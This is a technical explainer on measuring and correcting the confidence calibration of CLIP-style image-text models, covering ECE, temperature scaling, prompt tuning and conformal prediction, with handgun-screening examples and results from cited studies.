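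Now suppose that 5 of the 60 pictures in the upper row show handguns, and that the model gets only 2 of them right. It gets 52 of the other 55 right, so the row still has 54 right answers and the ECE is still 0.05. But the model's accuracy on handguns is only 40%, while its confidence is 95%, and it has labelled the other three handguns as something harmless. Although five pictures are a small sample, a model that was right about 95% of handguns would get two or fewer out of five right only about once in 860 tests. Even if the model had got all five wrong, the ECE would have risen only to 0.07.

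The ECE also covers only the top label. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) at Google, gives a stricter definition of calibration, which requires the percentages for all labels to be right. For example, if a label gets 30% on a set of pictures, 30% of them should have that label. Most papers, including theirs, test only the top label because that is more practical. An alarm that goes off at 5% for "handgun" will often go off when another label scores higher, and the usual ECE doesn't measure whether that 5% is right.

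### How the bins affect the result

The tester needs bins because a single answer is either right or wrong, and hardly any two pictures get exactly the same confidence. If the bins are too wide, overconfidence on some pictures can cancel out underconfidence on others. Putting all 100 pictures from the example into one bin gives an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.84, so the ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.01 without any change to the model.

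If the bins contain too few pictures, chance alone can produce gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system is about 90% confident on every picture, and each bin has 10 pictures. Some bins will have 8 right answers and some 10, and the average gap will be about 7 percentage points. An operator who tested 100 pictures in ten bins could therefore measure an ECE of 7% even though the system is perfectly calibrated. With 400 pictures per bin, the average gap from chance is about 1.2 points.

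Researchers also choose different bins. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of pictures. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used 15 such bins. Others use 15 bins of equal width, so the top bin runs from 93.3% to 100%. That bin includes both 98.1% and 99.9%, which corresponded to real chances of 5% and 50% in the earlier example with rare handguns. A one-point difference in ECE between two papers may be due more to the bins than to the models.

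### Scores without bins

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p$ over the test pictures, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the true label. A picture adds 0.05 to the sum if its true label got 95%, 3.0 if it got 5%, and 6.9 if it got 0.1%. A few very confident mistakes can therefore account for most of the NLL.

The Brier score uses squared differences instead. For each label, the tester subtracts the model's probability from 1 if the label is true and from 0 if it is not, squares the result, and adds up the squares. For the earlier picture, the model gave 95.0% to "handgun", 4.7% to "power drill" and 0.2% to "hair dryer". The score is 0.005 if the picture shows a handgun and 1.81, close to the maximum of 2, if it shows a drill.

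Both scores are lowest on average when the model's percentages equal the true probabilities. The ECE can be zero for a model that gives every picture the same confidence, as long as that confidence equals its overall accuracy. The drawback of NLL and the Brier score is that they also depend on how accurate the model is. The following three invented systems each choose between two labels:

| System | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
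|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, always 90% confident | 0 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Right 90% of the time, always 99% confident | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Right 95% of the time, always 99% confident | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The system in the last row is overconfident, but it has the best NLL and Brier score because it makes half as many mistakes. If a supplier reports only one of these scores, a better score could reflect better accuracy, better calibration or both. The ECE and the accuracy together are easier to interpret.

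### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

An operator who sends pictures the model is unsure about to a human reviewer needs the model to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. A model can rank its answers well in this way and still be badly calibrated. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) illustrates this with two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always 95% confident. Model B is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 60% whenever it is right and 40% whenever it is wrong.

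Model A has an ECE of zero and Model B has an ECE of 0.40. But an investor who acts only on the predictions Model B makes with 60% confidence is never wrong, while every prediction from Model A has a 5% chance of being wrong. Galil and colleagues point out that NLL and the Brier score also fail to reflect this advantage.

A suitable measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Model B scores 1, while Model A scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, because all its answers have the same confidence. The investor would soon learn from labelled examples that Model B's 60% should be read as 100%. Adjusting Model A's confidence wouldn't separate its mistakes from its right answers, because they would all still have the same number. Poor ranking is therefore usually a more serious fault than poor calibration if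 people will review some of the pictures.

Another useful measure is coverage, the share of pictures a model can classify by itself while meeting a required accuracy. Galil and colleagues tested 523 image classifiers on ImageNet. The best could reach 99% accuracy on the 47% of pictures where it was most confident. EfficientNet-V2-XL couldn't reach even 95% accuracy on any share of the pictures. Yet it was more accurate overall than another model that reached 95% on half of them.

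Models with a higher AUROC tended to have a lower ECE, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.44). In the XCiT family of 28 models, however, those that ranked their answers better tended to be worse calibrated. An operator therefore has to measure both AUROC and ECE. Both metrics cover all classes together, so the operator should also check how well the "handgun" score separates pictures with handguns from those without.

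### The early results for CLIP

Minderer and colleagues tested whether modern neural networks are still badly calibrated, and larger ones worse, as a well-known 2017 study had found. Several newer kinds of image model were both accurate and well calibrated. They also tested CLIP, the only zero-shot model in the comparison, and judged it well calibrated given its accuracy. That judgment is relative to other models, so it doesn't show that CLIP is right 95% of the time when its confidence is 95%.

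Galil and colleagues likewise found that CLIP tends to be well calibrated. Their best CLIP model had an ECE of 1.3%, lower than that of 96% of the other models. But that model had an extra classification layer trained on labelled pictures, so the figure doesn't apply when an operator uses CLIP with only a typed list of labels. For some CLIP models, adding such a layer made calibration worse.

### The measurements for LiT

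In an appendix to *Three Towers*, Kossen and colleagues measured the calibration of their own three-tower model, of LiT and of a model trained from scratch. Of the seven test sets, five were ImageNet and its variants, one was CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and one was a version of CIFAR-10 with artificial damage such as blur. They kept the logit scale from training and didn't adapt the prompt templates.

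Kossen and colleagues report no ECE above 0.1 for the large models, so they were surprised at how well the training scale worked for labelling. But an ECE of 0.1 can mean that answers given with 95% confidence are right only 85% of the time, which is three times as many errors as an operator would expect.

LiT was also less well calibrated than the alternatives when its frozen image tower had been trained on ImageNet-21k. Its ECE was higher than the from-scratch model's on six of the seven sets, and higher than the three-tower model's on six of the seven. Kossen and colleagues don't establish why. The frozen tower may embed some pictures badly because its training didn't cover them well, and a single scale can't lower the confidence for those pictures alone. The difference was smaller when the image tower had been trained on the much broader JFT collection. Accuracy showed a similar pattern,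 and NLL and the Brier score broadly followed accuracy.

This is direct evidence about LiT, but it covers a narrow range. Apart from the CIFAR tests, all the tests take their labels from ImageNet's list, and none uses medical images, satellite images or security footage. Kossen and colleagues trained the models themselves, so a LiT model from another supplier could have a different ECE.

### When the training data changes

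The early studies of CLIP mostly used models that OpenAI had trained on its own private data. Results were less favourable for CLIP models trained on other datasets. The conference paper *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) reports that both the source and the amount of training data affect calibration. Models trained on different subsets of the public LAION dataset could be equally accurate but differ in calibration.

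*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, a longer study that extends that work, found that CLIP models trained on 80 million LAION pairs were clearly worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Tu and colleagues conclude that CLIP's good reputation comes mainly from the models trained on OpenAI's data. The 2024 study by Tu, Deng and colleagues covered 35 image-text models of several kinds and also found that some ImageNet classifiers had a lower ECE before any correction.

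The longer study also gives figures for individual models. These are base-size models, with averages over ImageNet and harder test sets related to it:

| Model | Training data | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | OpenAI's | 59% | 6% |
| CLIP | LAION, 400 million pairs | 61% | 13% |
| CLIP | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 64% | 13% |
| MetaCLIP | 400 million selected pairs | 67% | 9% |
| CLIP | DFN, 2 billion filtered pairs | 70% | 12% |
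| CLIP | CommonPool-L, unfiltered | 43% | 6% |
| CLIP | CommonPool-L, filtered | 53% | 11% |
| SigLIP | Google's | 68% | 8% |
| ViTamin | not given | 62% | 37% |

Several models in the table are more accurate than OpenAI's but have about twice its ECE. Filtering CommonPool, another public web collection, raised accuracy by ten points but almost doubled the ECE. The larger CommonPool models showed the same trade-off, with an ECE of 3% without filtering and 8% with it. Datasets other than OpenAI's can therefore produce a well-calibrated model, but cleaner training data doesn't guarantee one.

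An ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which a reliability diagram would show. ViTamin, a contrastive model with a different image tower design, had an accuracy of 62% and an ECE of 37%. Those figures would fit an average confidence of 99% if the model were consistently overconfident, or 25% if it were consistently underconfident. An operator relying on that confidence would trust far too many answers in the first case and send nearly everything to a human in the second. A larger version of ViTamin was the most accurate model in its comparison, at 79%, but still had an ECE of 21%.

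The study's summary table lists calibration as a weakness of SigLIP, but its main text describes the calibration error as low. SigLIP was more accurate than OpenAI's CLIP but slightly worse calibrated, with an ECE of 8% for the base model and 7% for the large one, compared with 6% for CLIP at either size. These figures don't apply to SigLIP 2, because its developers changed both the training objective and the data.

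### How the results fit together

These findings look contradictory mainly because people use "CLIP" both for OpenAI's models and for the method used to train them. OpenAI's models did well in most studies, but a new model trained the same way on other data may not.

OpenAI's result may also be partly luck. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives CLIP's learned temperature as 0.01, which puts the logit scale at OpenAI's ceiling of 100. Without that ceiling, the scale might have grown further and made the model more confident. If so, a limit that OpenAI chose for another purpose helps explain why CLIP's confidence matches its accuracy fairly well.

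Minderer and colleagues found that training data had little effect on the calibration of BiT models, which are ordinary classifiers. This seems to conflict with the later results. They compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million to 300 million images. After a simple correction of the confidence, one such model had an ECE between 1.8% and 1.9% regardless of how many images were used. But all the BiT models finished their training on ImageNet's labelled images, and this step could adjust their confidence to the test classes. A zero-shot CLIP model has no such final step, so differences in its web data probably affect its calibration more.

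The choice of test set can matter as much as the choice of model. Liang and colleagues measured the base-size OpenAI CLIP on eleven test sets, using the single template "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Its average ECE was 4.3%, but the results varied:

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 2.0% |
| Dishes of food | 83.7% | 2.1% |
| Types of aircraft | 23.9% | 5.5% |
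| Caltech, various objects | 94.0% | 5.9% |
| Satellite pictures | 42.1% | 7.1% |
| Textures | 44.3% | 8.2% |

The ECE on textures was four times that on ImageNet, with the same model and logit scale. On the deliberately difficult ImageNet-A, it was 8.3%. ECE doesn't always fall as accuracy rises. CLIP misclassified more than three quarters of the aircraft, yet its ECE there was slightly lower than on Caltech, where it was right 94% of the time.

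The label list can change the result too. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports zero-shot results for versions of the same eleven sets that contain only some of the classes. The ECE was 1.6% on Caltech, compared with 5.9% in Liang and colleagues' test, and 9.1% on satellite pictures, compared with 7.1%. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference. Rewording alone had only a modest effect in tests by Tu and colleagues, where OpenAI's base-size CLIP had an ECE of 5% to 7% with seven different sets of prompts. Several prompt sets written by language models made it more accurate but not better calibrated.

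### Tuning can raise accuracy and ruin confidence

If a supplier adapts a model before selling it, the original calibration results no longer apply. One popular method is test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompt separately for each picture. The program makes dozens of altered copies of the picture, for example by distorting it, and keeps those for which the model's confidence is highest. It then changes the prompt to increase the confidence of the averaged prediction on those copies. The method uses no labels, so it can increase confidence even when the top answer is wrong.

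In Liang and colleagues' tests, this raised CLIP's average accuracy on the eleven sets from 64.0% to 65.2%, but its average ECE rose from 4.3% to 11.3%, a loss of calibration that accuracy alone would not show. ECE rose from 2.0% to 10.6% on ImageNet and from 8.2% to 21.0% on textures.

On Caltech, however, the ECE fell from 5.9% to 4.4%. Since the tuning generally makes the model more confident, the untuned model was probably underconfident on that set. This suggests that CLIP's fixed logit scale is too low for some tasks and too high for others.

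Other forms of tuning can have a similar effect. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* also tested CoOp, which learns a prompt from labelled pictures, on classes it hadn't learned from. The average ECE rose from 4.4% to 12.5%, and accuracy fell from 74.3% to 68.3%. On types of aircraft, the ECE rose from 6.6% to 30.4%. An operator who tunes a prompt on handguns and drills and later adds "hair dryer" could therefore get less reliable confidence for the new label than with no tuning. Tu and colleagues found that fully retraining CLIP models on ImageNet's labels raised accuracy but also raised the calibration error on all their test sets.

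### Newer and more specialised models

In *Language as a Label*, Tang and Jacob (2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP, SigLIP and Meta CLIP 2, a multilingual model from 2025, on sorting photographs of people into three classes (sitting, standing, and walking or running). They write that the two CLIP models were better calibrated than SigLIP, but give no expected calibration error (ECE) values to support this. They attribute the difference to training with a softmax.

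The study is also far too small to settle the question. It had 285 photographs, so 15 equal bins would contain 19 each, and even a perfectly calibrated model with 69% accuracy would show an average gap of roughly 8 points between confidence and accuracy by chance. SigLIP got only 36.5% of the pictures right with the simplest prompts, barely better than guessing at random among three classes. That is surprising for a model that does well on ImageNet, and may point to a problem in the set-up. The larger study by Tu and colleagues is better evidence about SigLIP, and it found only a small disadvantage. An operator would have to measure the ECE of Meta CLIP 2, because the 9% for MetaCLIP in the earlier table is for its English-language predecessor.

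*Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested medical image-text models, including BioMedCLIP and MedCLIP, without training them on the tasks. The models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and the paper describes their calibration errors as severe. Training a model on images from a specialist field therefore doesn't ensure that its confidence matches its accuracy in that field. A supplier who has adapted a CLIP model to security footage should have to show how well it is calibrated on such footage.

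### What balanced tests miss

Most public tests use photographs in which one object is easy to see, and many, like ImageNet, have the same or similar numbers of pictures for each class. At an entrance screened for handguns, harmless objects may be a thousand times as common as handguns, so nearly all alarms can be false even if the ECE is zero.

Suppose a system chooses between "handgun" and "harmless object", is always 95% confident, and gets 95% of the pictures of each kind right. Its ECE on a balanced test is zero. Now 100,000 pictures from the entrance go through it, and 100 of them show handguns:

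| Label given | Pictures | Right | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Handgun" | 5,090 | 95 | 1.9% | 95% |
| "Harmless object" | 94,910 | 94,905 | 99.99% | 95% |
| Both together | 100,000 | 95,000 | 95% | 95% |

The ECE is still exactly zero, although 98 in 100 handgun alarms are false. All the pictures have the same confidence, so they fall into one bin, where underconfidence about harmless objects cancels out overconfidence about handguns. Even a test on pictures from the right camera would miss the problem if the tester calculated only the usual ECE. To find it, the tester has to compare confidence with accuracy separately for each label the model assigns.

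Few operators can wait for 100 real handguns, so they will probably stage some of the pictures. The tester then has to correct for how much rarer handguns are in real use. If the system flags 95 of 100 staged handguns and 500 of 10,000 pictures of ordinary visitors, 95 of the 595 alarms in the test are right, or 16%. At the real rate of one handgun per 1,000 pictures, the share would be the 1.9% in the table, provided the staged handguns look like those a visitor would actually carry.

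## Correcting confidence and setting error limits

If the entrance camera's model is overconfident, the operator can often remove much of the error in its confidence by dividing all the logits by one number. About 50 labelled pictures may be enough to estimate that number. The operator has to estimate it again after changing the model or its prompts, because several popular ways of raising accuracy also make the model overconfident. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of labels and limits how often the set omits the right one. Both methods can still fail on a rare class such as handguns, and both depend on later pictures resembling the ones used to set them up.

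### Temperature scaling step by step

Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_k$ by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The earlier picture had logits of 28 for "handgun", 25 for "power drill" and 22 for "hair dryer". With $T=2$ they become 14, 12.5 and 11. Subtracting 14 from each and taking exponentials gives

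$$e^{0}=1,\qquad e^{-1.5}=0.223,\qquad e^{-3}=0.050$$

These add up to 1.273, so "handgun" gets 79%, "power drill" 18% and "hair dryer" 4%. Before the correction, they had 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. The correction doesn't change the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. In a contrastive model, $T=2$ has the same effect as lowering the logit scale from 100 to 50.

To find the right $T$, the operator takes four steps:

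1. Label some pictures that nobody has used to train or tune the model.
2. Run the model on each picture and store the logits.
3. Search for the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on these pictures.
4. Use that $T$ for all later pictures, and check the calibration on a separate labelled set.

Suppose there are only two labels, their logits differ by 3 on every picture, and the label with the higher logit is right 80% of the time. The uncorrected confidence is 95%. The NLL is lowest when the confidence equals the accuracy, which requires $3/T=\ln 4$, so $T$ is about 2.2.

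Real logits differ from picture to picture, but the search is still easy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that there is a single best $T$ as long as the model gets at least one calibration picture wrong. If it gets them all right, a smaller $T$ always lowers the NLL, and the search drives every confidence towards 100%. This can happen with a small set. A model that is right 95% of the time has about a 1 in 13 chance of getting all 50 pictures right in a set of that size. A simple safeguard is to require $T$ to be at least 1, so the correction can never raise confidence.

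Some suppliers provide only percentages, not logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that the operator can then raise each percentage to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results to add up to 100%. With $T=2$, this means taking square roots, so 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2% again become about 79%, 18% and 4%. The supplier has to provide the percentages for all labels, not just the top one, and shouldn't round small values to zero.

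### What one number can't repair

A single $T$ changes the confidence for all classes together, so it can't fix a class that is wrong more often than the rest. Suppose a system has two labels and is 95% confident on every picture. Half its answers are "handgun" and half are "power drill":

| Label given | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence with T = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Handgun" | 60% | 95% | 78% |
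| "Power drill" | 95% | 95% | 78% |

The best $T$ brings the confidence down to the overall accuracy of about 78%. The system is still overconfident about handguns, and its confidence about drills, which was accurate before, is now too low. The ECE nevertheless falls to zero, because all the answers are in the same bin.

More flexible corrections can treat classes differently. Matrix scaling multiplies the list of logits by a table of learned numbers and adds a learned offset for each class. This requires 12 learned numbers for three labels but about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so it needs far more labelled pictures. It can also lower accuracy by changing which label comes first. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear kind that never changes the chosen label.

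A random sample of pictures from the entrance may also miss rare classes. If one picture in 1,000 shows a handgun, 50 pictures chosen at random will include no handguns about 95% of the time, and $T$ would then be estimated from harmless objects alone. The operator can add staged pictures of handguns, estimate $T$ on similar numbers of each class, and then correct the percentages for the real frequencies.

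### How many pictures, and of what

Tu and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to their 35 image-text models and to the ImageNet classifiers. They estimated $T$ on ImageNet photographs, then measured calibration on other photographs and on harder sets, such as sketches of the same classes. After scaling, the average ECE fell to about 0.05 for the image-text models but rose to 0.15 for the ImageNet classifiers. Unlike the classifiers, the image-text models remain well calibrated with the same $T$ when the style of the pictures changes.

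The researchers then tried smaller calibration sets. The ECE levelled off after 40 to 50 randomly chosen pictures, close to its value with the full set. Such a small set has no pictures of most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and it is enough only because the method estimates a single number for all classes.

This is an average over ten random draws, and a single draw can be worse. In the example with two labels and 80% accuracy, the accuracy measured on 50 pictures would typically be off by about 6 points, and so would the corrected confidence. Fifty pictures may be enough to improve on an ECE of 15%, but they are far too few to show that the corrected system is well calibrated.

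Tu and colleagues also changed the label list between estimating $T$ and using it. A $T$ estimated on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, considerably reduced the ECE on sketches and renditions of ImageNet classes. For narrow labels such as "backpack", a $T$ estimated with broad labels such as "bag" worked almost as well as one estimated with the narrow labels. Changing the prompts made little difference. An operator who adds "hair dryer" to the list can therefore keep the old $T$ until there are labelled pictures for checking it on the new list.

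If no labelled pictures are available, an image generator can supply them. Tu and colleagues had a language model describe each class and an image generator draw one picture per class from these descriptions. On sketches, using these pictures reduced the average ECE over four label lists from 0.17 to 0.07. For one list it was still 0.12, compared with the best result of 0.04. Generated handguns would probably be in plain view, like most handguns in web pictures, so they would be a poor basis for estimating how often the model is wrong about half-hidden ones.

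### Beyond photographs of objects

All these tests used pictures of objects, including sketches and paintings. An operator working with satellite images, X-rays or security footage needs other evidence.

In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's base-size CLIP on satellite images and textures as well as objects. Their reliability diagram confirms that CLIP is underconfident on Caltech. Correcting this requires a temperature $T$ below 1, which would make CLIP more overconfident wherever it already is.

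The same study applied temperature scaling, with $T$ estimated on source data and not on each test set, to versions of CLIP that adapt themselves during use. TPT is the test-time prompt tuning described earlier, which adjusts the prompt separately for each picture. TDA instead stores features of earlier test pictures, with the labels the model gave them, and uses them to refine later answers. The table gives the ECE in percent:

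| Test set | TPT | TPT, scaled | TDA | TDA, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.6 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Textures | 21.1 | 14.9 | 16.5 | 8.9 |
| Satellite pictures | 16.0 | 12.1 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Types of aircraft | 11.9 | 7.5 | 18.0 | 9.2 |
| Dishes of food | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Average of all eleven sets | 9.3 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 5.9 |

Scaling lowered both averages, but it left large errors on textures and made TDA's calibration worse on satellite pictures. On food, where TDA was already almost perfectly calibrated, scaling raised its ECE from 0.9% to 6.8%. These results come from adapted models and don't directly apply to plain CLIP, but they are still a good reason to estimate $T$ on pictures from the intended use. Neither study tested medical images or security footage.

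### Prompt tuning

An operator may also want to improve accuracy by tuning the prompt on labelled pictures. The earlier results for CoOp, a widely used method for this, showed large calibration errors on classes that were not part of the tuning. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* adds that the tuned model is underconfident on the classes it learned from and overconfident on new ones.

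A single $T$ can't correct both. A $T$ above 1 reduces the overconfidence on new classes but makes the model even less confident on the tuned ones. The paper gives these average ECEs, in percent, for three tuning methods on eleven datasets:

| Tuning method | Tuned classes | Tuned classes, scaled | New classes | New classes, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 6.4 | 3.0 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| MaPLe | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
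| KgCoOp | 6.0 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 5.2 |

Temperature scaling halved CoOp's calibration error on the tuned classes, but it increased the calibration error on new classes for the other two methods. The results with and without scaling probably come from separate training runs, because CoOp's accuracy on the tuned classes is 81.0% without scaling and 83.1% with it, and temperature scaling can't change accuracy. Differences of a point or less therefore mean little.

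The table also shows that prompt tuning need not worsen calibration. Even without scaling, KgCoOp had an ECE of 3.7% on new classes, compared with 4.4% for untuned CLIP. The safest course for an operator is to measure calibration separately for labels used in tuning and for new ones, and to repeat the measurement whenever labels are added.

### Adapting during use

Test-time methods need no labelled pictures, so they suit an operator who has none from the entrance. Jiang and colleagues compared five of them on four harder variants of ImageNet. Plain CLIP averaged 57.2% accuracy with an ECE of 5.0%. TPT raised accuracy to 59.8% and ECE to 12.1%. TPS, which shifts the text embeddings of the classes, reached 63.2% accuracy but an ECE of 28.5%.

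Much of this damage occurred on pictures whose label the adaptation didn't change. On ImageNet-A, four of the methods kept CLIP's original label for 61% to 90% of the pictures. Accuracy on those pictures couldn't have changed, but average confidence rose by 9 to 30 points and the ECE by 9 to 20 points.

At the entrance, this could move a picture across an alarm threshold even though the model's classification of it hasn't changed. A supplier who turns on such a feature in an update can therefore truthfully report better accuracy, even though the update makes every existing threshold wrong.

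### Remedies and what they need

Some remedies change the tuning itself. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* adds two terms to the loss. The first rewards a large average margin (the gap between the logit of the right label and the highest logit among the wrong ones) and penalises margins that vary a lot between pictures. Used alone, this term can worsen calibration on new classes, because widening the gap between the top two labels also makes wrong answers more confident. The second term therefore keeps the average and spread of the tuned text embeddings close to those of the original CLIP.

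With both terms, CoOp's ECE fell from 12.5% to 4.8% on new classes. On the tuned classes it fell to 2.9%, about the same as with temperature scaling. The extra training is therefore mainly worthwhile if the operator expects to add labels later. It requires labelled pictures (16 per class in these tests) and access to the tuning process.

DAC is simpler because it leaves the tuned prompt unchanged. It sets the temperature for new classes using the distances between the text embeddings of the labels. In the same tests, it reduced CoOp's ECE on new classes to 7.0% but raised KgCoOp's from 3.7% to 4.5%.

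*Prompting without Panic* (Hebbalaguppe, Kandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a poor starting prompt is one cause of overconfidence in test-time prompt tuning (TPT). Its method asks a language model for visual features of each class and adds the two most relevant to the prompt. During tuning, it keeps embeddings for the same class close together and pushes different classes apart. The paper reports an average ECE of 4.1%, compared with 11.7% for ordinary TPT.

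This method needs no labelled pictures, but the program must be able to change the prompts, and the language model has to suggest features that separate the classes. For "handgun" it might suggest a grip and a trigger, which wouldn't distinguish a handgun from a power drill.

Jiang and colleagues propose a remedy that works on the output of any test-time method. It compares the percentages before and after adaptation using their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the labels:

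$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Suppose plain CLIP gives the three possible labels for a picture probabilities of 79%, 18% and 4%, which have an entropy of 0.62, and adaptation changes them to 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%, with an entropy of 0.21. The program then raises the temperature for this picture to $T=2$, which brings the entropy back to 0.62. If adaptation had increased the entropy, the program would not change the result. The adapted model still chooses the label, but its prediction can't have lower entropy than plain CLIP's.

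On the ImageNet variants, the correction reduced the ECE from 12.1% to 5.6% for TPT and from 28.5% to 8.2% for TPS. It works less well where plain CLIP is underconfident. On Caltech, a method called DPE had reduced the ECE from 5.1% to 1.7%, and the correction raised it to 5.4%.

The main differences between the remedies are in what the operator must have:

| Remedy | Used for | What it needs | Average ECE before and after |
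|---|---|---|---|
| Two extra training terms | Prompt tuning on labelled pictures | Labelled pictures and access to the tuning | 12.5% to 4.8% (CoOp, new classes) |
| DAC | New labels after prompt tuning | Text embeddings of the labels | 12.5% to 7.0% (CoOp, new classes) |
| Class features from a language model | Test-time prompt tuning | Class names, a language model, access to the prompts | 11.7% to 4.1% |
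| Restoring the original entropy | Any test-time method | All percentages before and after adaptation | 12.1% to 5.6% (TPT), 28.5% to 8.2% (TPS) |

The averages come from different test sets, so the rows don't show which remedy is best. An operator who has labelled pictures from the entrance should use them to check the result, whichever remedy the supplier chose.

### A set of labels with an error limit

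Even a well-corrected percentage comes without a guarantee. Conformal prediction gives one, but for a set of labels instead of a single answer. Suppose the operator wants the right label to be missing from the set for at most 5% of pictures, and has 99 labelled calibration pictures:

1. Run the model on each of the 99 pictures and compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability of the true label.
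2. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest.
3. For a new picture, return every label whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no larger than that.

If the 95th smallest score is 0.96, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 4%. The earlier picture had probabilities of 95.0% for "handgun", 4.7% for "power drill" and 0.2% for "hair dryer", so its set contains "handgun" and "power drill". With a better model, the 95th smallest score might be 0.60, which would raise the minimum to 40% and leave only "handgun" in the set.

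In general, with $n$ calibration pictures and an error limit of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. For 99 pictures and 5%, this gives 100 × 0.95 = 95.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. Suppose the new picture is added to the 99 and all 100 are sorted by the score of their true label. If the new picture comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the first 95, in which case its true label is in the set. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model makes the sets larger.

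The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 pictures, the actual rate for a given set typically differs from 95% by about 2 points, and about one set in 20 gives a rate below 91%. An operator who needs a rate closer to the target has to label more pictures.

### Results for CLIP

In *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025) tested this on 15 datasets, including satellite pictures, textures and types of aircraft. They used half of each dataset's test pictures for calibration and the other half for testing, and repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits.

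With an error limit of 5%, the base-size CLIP model's label sets included the right label for 95.0% of the pictures, as expected from the theory, but they contained 10.2 labels on average. With a limit of 10%, the average was 5.5. A smaller CLIP model averaged 19.2 and 10.8 labels at the same limits. The longest label lists had 1,000 classes, so narrowing the choice to ten can still be useful to a human reviewer. With a list of only three labels, however, the system would return all three when it can't tell them apart.

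Another scoring method, APS, adds up the percentages from the top label down to the true one. With an error limit of 5%, its sets had 16.9 labels on average, but the error rate varied a little less between classes. Temperature scaling had no effect with the simple score described above, but APS sets became smaller when the percentages were more extreme. Calibrating an overconfident model requires less extreme percentages, so an operator may want one temperature for the displayed percentages and another for the sets.

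Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues also propose Conf-OT, a way to make the sets smaller. It batches the new pictures with the calibration pictures and adjusts their percentages so that each label's overall share matches its share in the calibration set. This reduced the average set from 10.2 to 8.0 labels at the 5% limit and raised accuracy from 63.8% to 66.7%. The method assumes that each class is as common in use as in calibration. If half the operator's calibration pictures were staged handguns, it would raise the handgun percentage for far too many of the visitors' pictures.

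### The limit is an average over classes

The 95% applies to coverage, the share of pictures whose true label is in the set, measured over all pictures together. If one picture in 1,000 shows a handgun, a system could leave "handgun" out of the set for every handgun picture and lower coverage by only 0.1 percentage points.

The CLIP tests show such differences between classes. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues measured how far each class's coverage was from the target, and found an average gap of 6.1 points at the 5% limit. No class can be more than 5 points above the 95% target, so some classes must have had a measured coverage below 89%. Chance explains part of the gap. With 25 test pictures per class, as in half of ImageNet's test set, a system with the same true coverage for every class would still show an average gap of about 3.5 points.

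To protect one class, the operator can calibrate it separately. For handguns, the operator scores 99 pictures of them, takes the 95th smallest score, and uses it only to decide whether "handgun" belongs in the set. If that score is 0.98, the program includes "handgun" whenever that label's probability is at least 2%. The same counting argument then applies to handguns alone, and the result doesn't depend on how common they are at the entrance.

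The guarantee comes with more false alarms. It doesn't limit how often an ordinary visitor's picture gets "handgun" in its set, so the operator has to measure that separately. It also holds only for handguns like the 99 used for calibration. If those were staged in plain view, half-hidden handguns could get "handgun" in their sets much less often.

### How the guarantee breaks

Anyone who uses the calibration pictures to adapt the model loses the guarantee. Suppose the operator tunes a prompt on the 99 pictures and then computes their scores with the tuned model. The model has learned to give these pictures' true labels high probabilities, so their scores are lower than those of new pictures. In an extreme case, it might give nearly all of those labels 99.9%. The cutoff would then be 0.001, and the set for a new picture would leave out any label below 99.9%, even the right one, so some sets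 might be empty.

The counting argument fails because the new picture is no longer equally likely to be in any place. One solution is to use separate labelled pictures for tuning and calibration. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that this may be unrealistic where examples are scarce, as with rare diseases. Conf-OT avoids the problem by treating calibration and new pictures alike and using the calibration labels only to measure how common each class is.

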